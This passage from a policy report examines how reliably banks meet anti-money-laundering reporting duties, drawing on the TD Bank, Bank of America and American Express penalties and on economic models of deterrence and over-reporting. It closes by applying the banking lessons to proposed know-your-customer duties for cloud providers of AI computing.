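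The chance in the first column covers every stage from detection to penalty. If the authorities notice half of the failing firms, consider four-fifths of those cases serious and impose a penalty in three-quarters of the serious ones, the chance is 30 percent.

Luck widens the range further. If each failing firm has a 10 percent chance of being penalized, exactly three penalties would occur about 24 percent of the time with 30 failing firms and about 14 percent of the time if all 50 were failing. Three penalties are therefore compatible with a few failing firms and with an industry in which almost every firm fails.

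The chance of a penalty also changes from year to year. The law firm Paul, Weiss adds up American penalties and asset seizures for money-laundering and sanctions violations:

| Year | Total |
|---|---|
| 2020 | $960 million |
| 2021 | $630 million |
| 2022 | $3.88 billion |
| 2023 | $3.96 billion |
| 2024 | $3.55 billion |
| 2025 | about $940 million |

The total fell by almost three-quarters between 2024 and 2025, probably because the government changed its priorities and no case as large as TD Bank's happened to finish in 2025. Banks are unlikely to have become so much more reliable in a year.

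Some firms are also more likely to be penalised than others. Authorities tend to return to firms they have already penalised, as they did with TD Bank. In August 2026 FinCEN imposed a $125 million penalty on a large broker-dealer (a firm that trades securities for itself and its customers) that had already paid $14.5 million in 2018, according to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). This may be because firms that break the rules keep breaking them, or because authorities pay more attention to firms they have already penalised, and the list of penalties would look the same either way.

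### Counting firms and counting transactions

Even a perfect count of failing firms would not tell the state how many reports it is missing. Imagine that five of the 50 firms each handle 12 percent of all reportable events, and that the other 45 share the remaining 40 percent equally. Three firms then fail to report half of their events:

| Which three firms fail | Share of firms failing | Share of all events missed |
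|---|---|---|
| Three of the largest | 6% | 18% |
| Three of the smallest | 6% | about 1.3% |

Counted by firm, 94 percent of the industry does its job in both cases. An investigator looking for a particular payment would care much more about the second figure. The actual cases are closer to the first row, since TD Bank and Binance were both among the largest firms in their industries.

Failures at different firms can also share a cause. Merrill Lynch, Bank of America's brokerage arm, relied on its parent's monitoring software. In June 2026 it agreed to pay the SEC $7.5 million for failing to file numerous SARs between April 2020 and September 2024. According to AML Intelligence, Merrill investigated only customers whose alerts reached a certain score in that software, and neither admitted nor denied wrongdoing. A list of penalised firms would include both Merrill and its parent, although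 much of the failure came from one system.

### Bank of America

On October 13, 2026, the U.S. Treasury announced more than $1.21 billion in penalties against Bank of America, the second-largest bank in the country. FinCEN imposed $1.2 billion, of which $750 million goes to the OCC. The bank also agreed to pay $11.6 million for apparent sanctions violations.

The case is a good test of whether TD Bank was an exception, because Bank of America has several times TD's American assets and had spent heavily on compliance. Bank of America admits the violations and the entire statement of facts in FinCEN's order, which covers January 2018 to July 2025. TD Bank and Binance admitted only the facts in their guilty pleas, though those pleas carry more weight than Bank of America's admissions in a civil settlement.

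Its monitoring software, Event Processor, scored each alert, grouped the alerts by customer and normally opened a case only when a group reached 20 points within 13 months. According to Legal 500's *Record Penalty Against Bank Of America Demonstrates That Core AML Violations Remain* (2026), the 20-point threshold came from "stakeholder judgment" and stayed in place until December 2023. Some high-risk factors counted for only one point, so a customer could set off nineteen such alerts in a year without triggering a case.

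The bank tested this threshold, a kind of testing that TD Bank had largely stopped doing. Staff examined groups that had scored just below 20 points and found that between 38 and 45 percent of them warranted a SAR. That is a very poor result, and the bank should have lowered the threshold.

Instead, the bank recalibrated the software in 2021, which lowered risk scores overall. It presented the change as "case load reduction" with a "permissible" loss of SARs. Some loss is reasonable, since a bank cannot investigate every alert and every threshold loses some reports. But for most of the period the bank had no objective limit on how much it could lose, and its own tests had already shown that the loss was large.

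In 2023 another test had an unfavourable result. The head of the bank's financial crimes department told a senior manager to repeat it, and the second test found that the software was "working as intended". The bank lowered the threshold that December anyway, expecting the number of investigations to double.

A review of old alerts then found nearly 8,900 SARs that the bank should have filed, covering almost $4 billion. This count alone does not give a reliability rate, which also depends on how many SARs the bank filed properly. If it filed 100,000, it missed about 8 percent of the SARs it should have filed, and if it filed 20,000, it missed about 31 percent. The review also provides little information about payments that the software barely covered.

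According to OCC figures cited in *What A $1.2 Billion Lesson Means For Your AI Strategy* (Crowley and Priamursky, 2026), investigators never received 18 to 44 percent of the suspicious activity that the bank's system captured between 2019 and 2023. This range resembles the 38 to 45 percent from the threshold tests, but the tests measured how much of a small part of that activity deserved a report. In 2024 the bank also had 200,000 alerts with no investigator.

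The software had some gaps of the kind found at TD Bank, including only limited coverage of deposited money orders, cheques and similar instruments. Two customers that ran online car auctions received more than 680,000 money orders between October 2020 and May 2025. These formed about 220,000 suspicious groups worth over $660 million in total. The average group was worth about $3,000, the amount at which buyers have to identify themselves, and many were worth just under that. FinCEN linked the pattern to a known method of turning criminal cash into cars for export.

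In 2022, Bank of America's compliance staff recommended closing the accounts of one of these customers, after more than 100 money-laundering cases. The staff who managed the relationship objected that the customer was "a large and valued client", and the bank adopted a plan to reduce the risk instead.

### Investigations that began outside the bank

For several years, more than a third of Bank of America's investigations began with a subpoena, a police inquiry or another outside event. FinCEN concluded that the bank had in effect outsourced much of its detection to law enforcement and other financial institutions, according to International Business Times' *Bank of America Hit With $1.2 Billion Penalty Over Money Laundering Failures*.

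Some of these investigations are useful, because when the police ask about one account, the bank may find others connected to it. But a SAR that only repeats what the police already suspected adds little and may arrive long after the deadline, though it still counts in the bank's statistics. A bank that reported only customers the police had asked about could file thousands of SARs without detecting anything on its own.

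The practice also biases the evidence people use to judge a bank. Some SARs may exist only because investigators asked, so if investigators usually find SARs on the people they are investigating, the system may seem to work better than it does.

### Whether the three cases are exceptions

Bank of America's case makes it much harder to dismiss TD Bank as an exception. Both banks had large compliance departments and monitoring software, and both left the software poorly adjusted for years. Bank of America's conduct is harder to excuse in one respect, because its own tests showed what it was missing.

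Five days earlier, the OCC and the Federal Reserve had fined American Express $350 million. The Straits Times' *Amex fined US$350 million for anti-money laundering lapses* reports the OCC's finding that the company had failed to properly identify and report about $13 billion of suspected trade-based money laundering over the past decade. The company had concentrated on its deposit accounts and paid too little attention to its much larger credit card business. American Express neither admitted nor denied the findings, according to Business Standard's *American Express fined $350 mn for weak anti-money laundering system*, so they are weaker evidence than Bank of America's admissions.

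Binance and Danske Bank still look unusual. Bank of America filed SARs throughout. FinCEN complained that it was unreasonably slow to hand over material, but that is far less serious than what Danske admitted. Large American banks have repeatedly failed at monitoring, where a bank can miss a great deal without anyone lying outright.

Bank of America's failures had begun by January 2018, but the OCC first issued a public order against it in December 2024. For almost seven years, anyone who judged the bank by the absence of such an order would have wrongly classed it as reliable. The order did not solve the problem. *OCC Hits Bank of America With Record $750 Million Penalty* (2026) reports that the bank completed few of the significant steps it had agreed to. The bank says it has invested billions of dollars in technology and is "far along" with the work, according to ETV Bharat's *US Hits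 Bank Of America With $1.2 Billion Fine* (2026).

Regulators selected these cases as well, so they raise the minimum number of failing firms without providing a rate.

### What the millions of reports show

American firms report on an enormous scale and clearly do much of what the law requires. FinCEN counted about 4.6 million SARs and 20.8 million CTRs in its review of fiscal 2023. PolicyRisk, a policy reference site, gives a figure of about 4 million SARs a year in 2026. The 8,900 reports that Bank of America missed over several years equal about 0.2 percent of the SARs filed in fiscal 2023 alone.

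The reports are also useful. FinCEN used them to find about $17.5 billion in suspicious activity related to health care, according to Compliance Week. In its order against Bank of America, FinCEN calls such reports "essential financial intelligence". FinCEN runs the system and has an interest in defending it, but investigators probably would not have discovered TD Bank's false cash reports if they did not read the reports they receive.

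None of this measures reliability. A filing count gives the number of reports made and leaves out the number that firms should have made:

| | Reportable events | Reports filed | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| Bank B | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |

Bank B files more than three times as many reports as Bank A, but it misses 700 events while Bank A misses 10.

There is some evidence that this happens in practice. Gao, Pacelli and Schneemeier (2022) studied how banks' SAR filings changed with the growth of shale gas production in unrelated states. Such growth affects a bank's finances for reasons that have nothing to do with crime among its other customers, so it helps to separate cause from coincidence. Banks that benefited more from shale growth filed fewer SARs, and the number of SARs a bank filed predicted later violations. Gao and colleagues conclude that lax banks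 and criminal customers tend to find each other. A large number of SARs may therefore be a sign of risky customers as much as of diligent staff. (Firms can also report too much, which is a separate problem.)

### Experiments on firms that nobody suspected

Researchers can avoid the bias in enforcement data by choosing the firms themselves. For *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers who wanted to set up shell companies. They sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 firms that form such companies, in 182 countries. International rules require these firms to establish who their customers are. The researchers made some customers seem ordinary and others seem likely to be involved in corruption or terrorism.

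In 48 percent of replies, the firms did not ask for proper identification, and in 22 percent they did not ask for any identity documents. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. A country's reputation was therefore a poor guide to what its firms did, which is a reason to be careful about judging unpenalised firms by their reputations.

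These percentages cover only the firms that replied, so the share of all approached firms that were willing to deal with an unidentified customer was lower than 48 percent. Some of the others may have ignored the email because it looked suspicious, which would be a kind of compliance, and some may have been busy. The study has nevertheless stood up well. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017), a version covering 176 countries, appeared in a peer-reviewed journal.

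In *Banking bad?* (2024), the same three researchers, Findley, Nielson and Sharman, then formed real shell companies and used them to ask all the world's internationally connected banks for corporate accounts. Some of the companies looked like a high risk for corruption, terrorist financing or tax evasion, and others looked innocuous. Banks are supposed to take a "risk-based approach", so they should have been more cautious with the risky companies.

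Accounts of the results differ. In an early version, Nielson (2021) reported that banks were "remarkably insensitive to risk in opening accounts", contrary to what other scholars had expected. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) described banks as turning a blind eye in its article on the study, *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021). The journal version, *Banking Bad?* (2025), is more cautious and reports small effects. Banks responded somewhat to risks associated with particular countries, and there was little sign that the prospect of more revenue changed their behaviour.

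The later version deserves more weight because it passed peer review. It suggests that banks notice a customer from a notorious country but react weakly to other signs of risk. It is also some evidence against the idea that banks are simply greedy, at least when a stranger writes to them.

Both experiments test only how firms respond to new customers, which concerns the duty to collect information. A bank that answers an email may still reject the application once it sees the documents, and a bank that asks every customer for a passport may still fail to monitor payments, as TD Bank did. Testing reporting in the same way would be much harder, because researchers would have to send suspicious payments through real accounts and, since SARs are secret, could not find out whether the bank had filed one.

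### The FinCEN Files

SARs rarely become public, but in September 2020 BuzzFeed News, the ICIJ and other news organisations published the FinCEN Files, a leak that included more than 2,100 of them. The banks' reports covered more than $2 trillion in transactions made between 1999 and 2017.

Many of the SARs described customers whom the banks continued to serve. HSBC first reported suspicions about WCM777, a Ponzi scheme, in October 2013, and kept moving millions of dollars for it into 2014. HSBC says it has always met its legal duties on reporting. That may be true, because American law does not generally require a bank to close an account after filing a SAR. Police sometimes ask a bank to keep an account open so that they can follow the money.

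A bank can therefore be perfectly reliable in the sense defined above and still handle a lot of criminal money, because its reports help only if someone at the agency reads them and acts. The $2 trillion is the value of transactions that banks considered suspicious, so, like the €200 billion at Danske Bank's Estonian branch, it does not measure proven crime.

The leak cannot show how often banks behave this way, because it contained less than 0.02 percent of the more than 12 million SARs that firms filed between 2011 and 2017, and the sample was far from random. Officials had gathered many of the documents for congressional investigations into Russian interference in the 2016 election, and others for law enforcement. The files also consist of reports that banks filed, so they omit suspicious payments that banks never noticed.

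## What a firm gains and risks by failing to report

A bank that monitors and reports less than the law requires saves money on staff and software, and keeps customers whom stricter checks would drive away. In return it risks a penalty. If it cares only about profit, it will comply when this condition holds:

*Cost of complying < (chance of a penalty × size of the penalty) + other expected losses*

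The cost of complying includes the profit from customers the bank would have to turn away. The chance of a penalty depends on every stage from detection to payment. A bank that fails to report can also face outside monitors and limits on growth, and lose customers after a scandal. The legal scholars Arlen and Kahan explain that American firms that commit a crime face heavier fines, and are more likely to be convicted, if they also failed in duties meant to help detect it.

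### Ten years of savings and one penalty

Suppose a bank saves $200 million a year by not improving its monitoring, and after ten years it either pays a $3 billion penalty or pays nothing. The penalty is close to what TD Bank paid, but the saving is hypothetical.

The savings add up to $2 billion, so the bank gains on average unless the chance of a penalty exceeds two-thirds. However, the savings come early and the penalty comes late. A bank that can earn 10 percent a year on its money needs to set aside only $1.16 billion today to pay $3 billion in ten years. The table gives the bank's expected gain in today's money, with each saving arriving at the end of its year and the penalty at the end of the tenth:

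| Chance of a penalty | No discounting | 5% a year | 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1,700 million | $1,360 million | $1,113 million |
| 30% | $1,100 million | $992 million | $882 million |
| 60% | $200 million | $439 million | $535 million |
| 90% | –$700 million | –$113 million | $188 million |
| Chance needed to deter the bank | 67% | 84% | Even certainty is not enough |

If the bank invested its savings at 10 percent, it could have almost $3.2 billion by the tenth year, more than enough to pay the penalty.

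If a bank that is caught also loses $2 billion through emergency repairs and lost growth, the chance of being caught needed to deter it falls to 40 percent without discounting, 50 percent at a 5 percent discount rate and 64 percent at a 10 percent rate. A loss of that size is plausible for TD Bank, given its asset cap and repair bill. American Express fared better in October 2026. The Straits Times reported that the company told investors its $350 million fine would not change its profit guidance for 2026, the cost of repairs would not change its guidance for 2027, and the orders did not cap its assets. It had already set aside part of the money, according to Protos' *American Express fined $350M for decade of suspected money laundering* (2026).

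Catching the bank sooner helps only if the penalty does not shrink in proportion. After three years the bank has saved $600 million, so a 20 percent chance of a $3 billion penalty would deter it. But if the authorities imposed $900 million for three years of failure, the chance would again have to be two-thirds.

### Managers who neither keep the saving nor pay the fine

The calculation treats the bank as a single person, but managers make the decision, while shareholders keep most of the saving and pay the fine. A manager who stays four years may get credit for keeping costs down and leave long before the bank is fined. At TD Bank, senior anti-money-laundering managers listed keeping costs flat among their accomplishments.

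Such a manager cares about his own bonus, his relations with colleagues and his chance of being dismissed or prosecuted. These concerns may lead him to do less than the bank's own interest requires.

In June 2026 EagleBank, an American community bank, admitted that it had wilfully failed to run an AML programme and had allowed a friend of its former chief executive to carry out a cheque fraud (Jarvis, 2026, *EagleBank To Pay $9.7M In Latest DOJ Nonprosecution Deal*). Compliance staff had recommended further review or closing accounts, and the fraud cost another financial institution about $6.3 million (National Law Review, 2026, *DOJ Announces $9.7 Million Resolution with Bank Over BSA/AML Compliance Failures*).

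EagleBank paid a $9 million penalty and gave up about $736,000 in overdraft fees from the accounts. If the fees were its only possible gain, an 8 percent chance of being caught should have deterred it. The bank also saved on compliance, so the chance needed to deter it was higher. But a favour to the chief executive's friend explains the conduct better than the bank's profit does.

Nobody seems to publish a full count of charges against individuals for AML failures. In the three main cases, prosecutors mostly charged the head of a founder-led firm or junior staff at a large bank. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, went to prison. The known criminal cases at TD Bank concern launderers and branch-level employees, not the executives who controlled the AML budget. Danish prosecutors dropped their case against Danske Bank's former chief executive.

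Zhao is the exception to whom the simple calculation best applies, because as Binance's main owner he kept much of what the company earned. At a bank with thousands of shareholders, prosecutors would also have to prove what each executive knew, and several committees often share responsibility for a weak monitoring system.

Regulators can punish managers without charging them. According to Protos, the Federal Reserve barred American Express from rehiring, as employees or consultants, people who took part in the misconduct, were formally disciplined for it and left the company over it. The order doesn't stop them from working for another bank.

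### When a gatekeeper can afford to refuse

Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asks when the law should hold people liable for misconduct that they could have prevented but neither committed nor mainly profited from. He calls these people gatekeepers, and his examples include accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. Unlike whistleblowers, who can only report wrongdoing, gatekeepers can stop it by refusing to cooperate.

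A gatekeeper is useful if it can recognise wrongdoing and loses little by refusing the business. An accountant with 500 clients loses only one fee by refusing to sign one client's false accounts. If a single client provides half of the accountant's income, the accountant has a strong reason not to look closely.

Danske Bank's Estonian branch was a poor gatekeeper by this standard because its foreign customers produced nearly all of its profits. Binance similarly depended on its largest traders. TD Bank could have lost any one customer without serious harm, but it did not pay for the software and staff it needed to recognise suspicious customers.

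The BSA reduces the commercial cost of reporting by keeping SARs secret and letting a bank keep serving the customers it reports, so those customers have no reason to leave. But every customer notices a request for a passport. A firm may therefore be willing to report customers it knows and still be reluctant to identify the others.

### How higher fines can produce worse reports

When detection is unlikely, the state can compensate by raising the penalty. It would need a penalty of more than $20 billion to deter the imaginary bank if the chance of a penalty were only 10 percent, even without discounting. The economist Gary Becker made the classic case for very high penalties in 1968. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, argues that this reasoning fails for banks because the state wants information from them. A bank that fears a large fine may report almost everything, and investigators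 then learn very little from its reports.

His model has five steps:

1. A customer makes a transfer, which is either laundering or legitimate.
2. The bank can pay to examine the transfer, which gives it an imperfect indication of which kind it is.
3. The bank decides whether to file a report. The report costs money to prepare and tells the government only that the bank considers the transfer suspicious.
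4. Investigators see whether there is a report and decide how hard to investigate.
5. If they prove laundering that the bank did not report, the bank pays a fine. It pays nothing for reporting an innocent customer.

Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 transfers are laundering and that the bank's examination is right 90 percent of the time. The bank will find 140 transfers suspicious, of which 45 are laundering and 95 are innocent. The other 860 will look innocent, although 5 of them are laundering.

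If the bank reports only the 140 transfers, a reported transfer has a 32 percent chance of being laundering, compared with 5 percent for transfers in general, so investigators have good reason to concentrate on the reports. Suppose they uncover 1 percent of the laundering that the bank does not report. Takáts's formulas then imply that they should work hard enough to uncover about 55 percent of the laundering among the reported transfers. In total they catch about 25 of the 50 launderers.

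Each transfer that looks innocent has a 0.58 percent chance of being laundering, and investigators have only a 1 percent chance of proving it if it is. If a report costs $100 to prepare and the fine is $1 million, the expected fine for not reporting is about $58, so the bank does not report. A fine of $1.72 million raises the expected fine to $100. Above that, reporting is cheaper for all 860 transfers, so the bank reports everything.

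| What the bank does | Reports per 1,000 transfers | Share of reports that concern laundering | Launderers caught, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examines nothing | 0 | – | about 4 |
| Reports what looks suspicious | 140 | 32% | about 25 |
| Reports everything | 1,000 | 5% | about 4 |

A fine can also be too small. In this example, if examining a transfer costs $10, the bank will not examine transfers when the fine is below about $53,000. As fines increase, prosecutions therefore rise and then fall, a pattern Takáts calls an "information Laffer curve".

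He proposes lower fines, a period without fines for banks that report well, or a fee for each report. A fee gives the bank a reason not to report customers it considers innocent, and the state could return the money to the industry as a whole. The model also implies that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because the government will investigate more harmful laundering more, which already increases the bank's risk of a fine.

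The weakest assumption in Takáts's model is that the bank is an honest informant. The model sets the bank's profit from the transfer at zero, so the bank has no reason to protect a valuable client. Binance and Danske Bank both protected valuable clients. Investigators can also search real suspicious activity reports, which include a written explanation, so an extra report does less damage than in the model.

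The apparent policy conflict between the model and the deterrence calculation depends on what the state punishes. Large fines for leaving whole types of payment unmonitored, or for lying to an examiner, encourage much less needless reporting than large fines for missing one ambiguous transaction. A bank cannot avoid a fine for unmonitored payments or lying merely by filing more SARs. Takáts says that American rules formally punish inadequate procedures, but that in practice authorities judge those procedures by whether the bank reported what later looked suspicious.

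### Cash thresholds and suspicion

This problem largely does not affect currency transaction reports. Banks do not use their own judgement to decide when to file them, so a larger fine mainly encourages a bank to file the reports the law requires.

Takáts explains that the precision of threshold reports is also their weakness, because it makes structuring possible. The United States introduced the SAR in 1996 and deliberately left "suspicious" vague so that criminals could not rely on a simple rule, but this vagueness also leads cautious banks to report too much.

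### Evidence for and against crying wolf

American figures from the years after 1996 fit the model. FinCEN's fines for neglecting SARs rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of SARs filed each year by banks and similar institutions grew by an average of about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined.

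In 2005, FinCEN complained of "defensive filing". It feared that banks believed they were safer with a policy to "file more reports, regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious".

The complaint is good evidence that defensive filing occurred, but the figures are weaker evidence that fines caused prosecutions to fall. They cover only a few years and have no comparison group, and prosecutors may have had other priorities after the attacks of September 2001. Takáts must also assume that the amount of laundering, which nobody can measure well, stayed roughly constant. He says only that his data are consistent with the model.

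By contrast, *Anti-money-laundering oversight and banks' reporting of suspicious transactions* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2024) found that banks in Italy filed more reports after an inspection, and that the additional reports included some that were useful to investigators. The study used confidential data on what investigators did with the reports. It also found some signs that banks had become better at screening as well as more diligent.

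This is strong evidence against the broader claim that pressure on banks always makes their reports worse. It does not refute the model, which concerns fines rather than inspections. An inspector can criticise poor reports as well as missing ones and may teach the bank something.

Another Italian study, *Type I, Type II Errors and Deterrence in Anti-Money Laundering* (dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022), found a trade-off between accurate reporting and deterring launderers. Some unnecessary reports may therefore be worth having if they discourage criminals from using banks.

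A bank can also report too much and too little at the same time. Its staff might file freely on customers an examiner is likely to ask about, while its software leaves most payments unmonitored. Bank of America's own tests found that many alerts that deserved a SAR never reached an investigator, which means the bank was reporting too little.

### Whether penalties and monitors change firms

Large banks often settle more than once. TD Bank's 2013 penalty did not prevent the failures behind its 2024 guilty plea. The campaign group Public Citizen argues in *Soft on Corporate Crime* that settlements that let companies avoid prosecution do not stop them from reoffending, and that most companies with several such settlements are large multinationals.

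That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. A multinational has more employees and transactions than a small firm, so it has more opportunities to break the law. Nobody knows how it would have behaved without the earlier settlement. *Crime and Punishment*, an academic study of corporate prosecution, notes that there is little empirical evidence on how different kinds of settlement affect firms' later behaviour.

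Penalty dates can also mislead, because two penalties issued close together may cover conduct from the same years. American Express agreed to a $108.7 million civil penalty in January 2025, less than two years before its AML fine. The government alleged, among other things, that employees had opened business credit cards with made-up tax numbers such as "123456788", according to EIN Presswire's *American Express Agrees to Pay $108.7M to Settle Allegations of Deceptive Marketing*. The alleged conduct took place between 2014 and 2021, and the AML failures ran from about June 2014 to May 2025, so most of the later case concerns events before the earlier penalty rather than a quick relapse after it.

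The best evidence on monitors comes from *Out of Site, Out of Mind* (Gallo, Lynch and Tomy, 2023), which compares how violations changed at companies with and without a monitor. It covers 193 agreements from 2001 to 2019 in which the Justice Department let listed companies avoid prosecution in return for reforms. About a third of the agreements required a monitor.

Companies with a monitor committed 18 to 25 percent fewer violations while the monitor was on site, or about 8 to 12 fewer each. After the monitor left, violations returned to their earlier level. The way managers talked about ethics and compliance in unscripted remarks to investors also improved during the monitor's stay, but that improvement disappeared too. More experienced monitors and longer stays produced more lasting changes in how managers talked.

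Prosecutors do not assign monitors at random, so companies with a monitor might differ from those without one in other ways. Gallo and colleagues got much the same results when they matched similar companies and similar agreements. They also checked whether regulators looked less closely when a monitor was present, and found no drop in environmental inspections.

The study counts violations of many kinds, from pollution to bribery, and leaves out companies that pleaded guilty, as Binance and TD Bank did. It still gives reason to doubt that three or four years of outside supervision will permanently change either company. Monitors also cost companies about 2 percent of net income, and the companies produced fewer innovations afterwards.

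### American policy in 2025 and 2026

The Justice Department has favored monitors more under some administrations than others. In May 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then head of its Criminal Division, issued new rules in *Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters*. The rules limit monitors' costs and require regular meetings between the company, the monitor and prosecutors, according to Morgan Lewis' *US Department of Justice Releases New Corporate Monitor Policy* (2025). Six months later, Compliance Week's *Assessing the impact of the DOJ's monitorship policy six months in* (2025) reported that the department had ended some monitorships early and kept others.

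In March 2026 the Justice Department issued its first corporate enforcement policy for all of its divisions. Chemerinsky and McCarthy (2026) write in *How DOJ Is Approaching Monitorship After Signaling Limits* that the policy rewards companies that report their own misconduct and indicates that prosecutors should impose monitors only in limited circumstances. This gives a firm more reason to confess, but also less reason to fear being caught if it no longer expects years of outside supervision.

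FinCEN's April 2026 proposal would also limit enforcement. Once a bank had properly established an AML programme, FinCEN would act mainly against significant or systemic failures. This would be a smaller change than it appears, because FinCEN's director described a similar policy in 2014 (Subject to Inquiry, *Old Wine, New Bottles*, 2026).

FinCEN's proposed rule would probably still cover a case like TD Bank's. According to Mondaq's *FinCEN Proposes Fundamental Reform Of AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026), a bank would fail the rule's test if it repeatedly neglected its controls for lack of resources, or if its risk assessment did not adequately cover serious risks. In September, American Banker's *FinCEN's AML overhaul* (2026) was still advising banks on how to prepare for a final rule.

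Other decisions have been stricter, including the October 2026 penalties against American Express and Bank of America. In November FinCEN proposed stronger rules on customer due diligence, according to Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence at Financial Institutions* (2026). A bank that decided in 2026 to spend less on monitoring could not safely assume that enforcement had ended.

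### Paperwork and useful information

The industry objects that the rules reward paperwork. An examiner can easily see that a bank has missed a deadline or failed to document a decision, but can rarely tell whether a report helped to catch anyone. A sensible bank will therefore spend money on what the examiner checks. Takáts's model gives some support to this complaint, since the bank in it is fined for failing to report but never for filing a useless report.

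The Treasury now accepts much of the argument. Secretary Bessent has said the government should keep criminals out of the financial system without "burying America's banks in more red tape", according to Mondaq's *Modernizing BSA/AML Compliance* (2026). FinCEN has proposed telling examiners not to replace a bank's reasonable judgement about risk with their own. National Law Review's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026) explains that FinCEN also concedes that no bank can detect every suspicious transaction. In return for this freedom, banks would have to focus on their greatest risks, and would get credit for giving the police "highly useful" information, according to Paul Weiss' *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to Fundamentally Reform BSA/AML Compliance*.

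Regulators do not accept the complaint as an excuse for spending too little. When the OCC fined American Express, it cited inadequate resources, inexperienced staff and weak training, and said a bank of that size should devote enough resources to the work (statement carried by Business Standard). The regulators are right about the largest cases. TD Bank's failure to monitor payments was more than a clerical problem, and even the errors on its cash forms led investigators to pursue the wrong people.

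Banks and examiners rarely know which reports were useful. Mondaq's *FinCEN's Revisions To AML/CFT Program* (2026) argues that FinCEN's proposed reform should be judged by whether it produces better-targeted reports and helps the police disrupt crime. But the proposal does not require FinCEN or the police to disclose more about how they use the reports, so a bank that wanted to file fewer, better reports would still have to guess which to leave out.

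## What cloud providers are asked to record, and how technology firms have met similar duties

As of December 2026, no American or European law appears to require a cloud provider to tell the government when a customer trains a large AI model. Researchers have proposed such a duty, modelled on the bank rules, and an American export rule that took effect in November requires some data centres to find out who owns their customers. No provider has yet had to comply with the full duty, so the closest evidence is how cloud providers have handled reports of child abuse, security logs, court evidence and sanctions.

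### What a provider sees without reading customer data

Suppose a company rents 20,000 AI chips for 90 days. Without opening the company's files, the provider knows who pays, which internet addresses the staff log in from, which chips they use and for how long. It needs most of this information to bill the company correctly.

The same information limits how much computing the customer can have done:

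*Operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds × share of maximum speed*

A US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision often used for training. At full speed, 20,000 of them would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. But chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and at 40 percent of full speed the total would be about 6 × 10²⁵. A cloud provider therefore could not tell from billing records alone whether a customer who rented that many chips for 90 days had passed the threshold, because it would also need to know how heavily the chips were used.

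Heim and colleagues examined the privacy policies of large and small providers and interviewed six of them to find out what they record:

| Information | Do providers collect it? | Can a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment card, IP address, device | Yes | Often |
| Type of hardware and hours of use | Yes | Hardly |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes | To some extent, probably at the cost of slower work |
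| How hard each chip and its memory are working | Some do | To some extent, probably at the cost of slower work |
| Code, training data and settings | No | Not applicable |

A provider therefore has better information about how much computing a customer uses than about who the customer is. A customer can give a false name more easily than it can hide its use of 20,000 chips. Resellers make the problem worse, because a provider that rents chips to a reseller may never learn who uses them. Binance had the same problem when it left brokers to identify their own clients.

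The provider may also need to know what the chips are doing. A large training run uses thousands of them at a nearly constant rate, creates regular patterns of traffic between machines and exchanges little data with the internet. In one experiment, software trained on more than 3,000 workloads distinguished ten kinds of AI model with 95 percent accuracy. Heim and colleagues warn that researchers in this field mostly ran the workloads themselves, on a small range of hardware, so results on a commercial cloud could be worse.

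Even 95 percent accuracy might not be enough. If 10 of 1,000 large jobs were reportable and the software misjudged 5 percent of both the reportable jobs and the rest, it would correctly flag nine or ten jobs and wrongly flag about 50. Unless staff checked the flags before sending them, roughly five out of six reports would concern jobs that were not reportable.

### Know your customer, for computing power

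*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the US government require identity checks on the largest users of AI chips. The checks would apply above a threshold of total operations, which the paper suggests setting at the amount used to train the leading models of the time, such as GPT-4. Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million, so the rule would not affect students and small companies.

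A provider would watch each customer's total and start the checks before the customer reached the threshold. It would then have to:

- establish the company's legal identity, directors and owners, and verify them against government registers
- ask what the computing power is for, and who else will use it if the customer sublets it
- watch for usage that does not fit the stated purpose, such as a pattern that looks like training from a customer who said it would only run finished models
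- report customers who match a "high-risk" profile defined by the government
- keep records of whom it supplied and whom it refused.

Some parts of the proposed profile, such as whether a customer appears on a sanctions list, are as mechanical as a currency transaction report. Others, such as whether a customer's funding is unclear, require judgement, as a suspicious activity report does.

Egan and Heim cite bank history as a warning. From 1972 to 1985 regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules, and few banks complied. After a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985, reporting rose sharply. This is only one before-and-after comparison, but the timing makes it fairly persuasive. Customers also became more evasive, and Egan and Heim expect AI developers to try a version of structuring, in which they split a project into parts that each stay below the threshold.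 Providers could catch this by sharing information, although US antitrust law may restrict what competitors tell each other.

Egan and Heim expect the cost to be low compared with the estimated $40.7 billion that American financial firms spent on fighting financial crime in 2022, because only a few providers and customers would be affected. This was a reasonable estimate in 2023, but it depends on the government raising the threshold, because more developers pass any fixed number of operations each year. Egan and Heim recommend regular reviews, but they point out that the threshold might have to fall if developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing.

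A stated purpose is also hard to verify. Some providers sell "confidential computing", which technically prevents them from seeing a customer's data. Egan and Heim would rely on the types of chip, how the customer connects the chips and the hours of use, which the provider already knows from the order.

### Records kept for a request, and reports sent unasked

The wider proposal by Heim and colleagues in 2024 gives providers four roles:

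| Role | What the provider would do | Nearest of the five duties |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protect data centres and customers' models from theft | None |
| Record keeper | Store information on who used how much computing power | Collecting, keeping |
| Verifier | Check who customers are and whether their usage matches what they declared | Collecting, monitoring |
| Enforcer | Limit or cut off service to customers who break the rules | None, although banks also close accounts |

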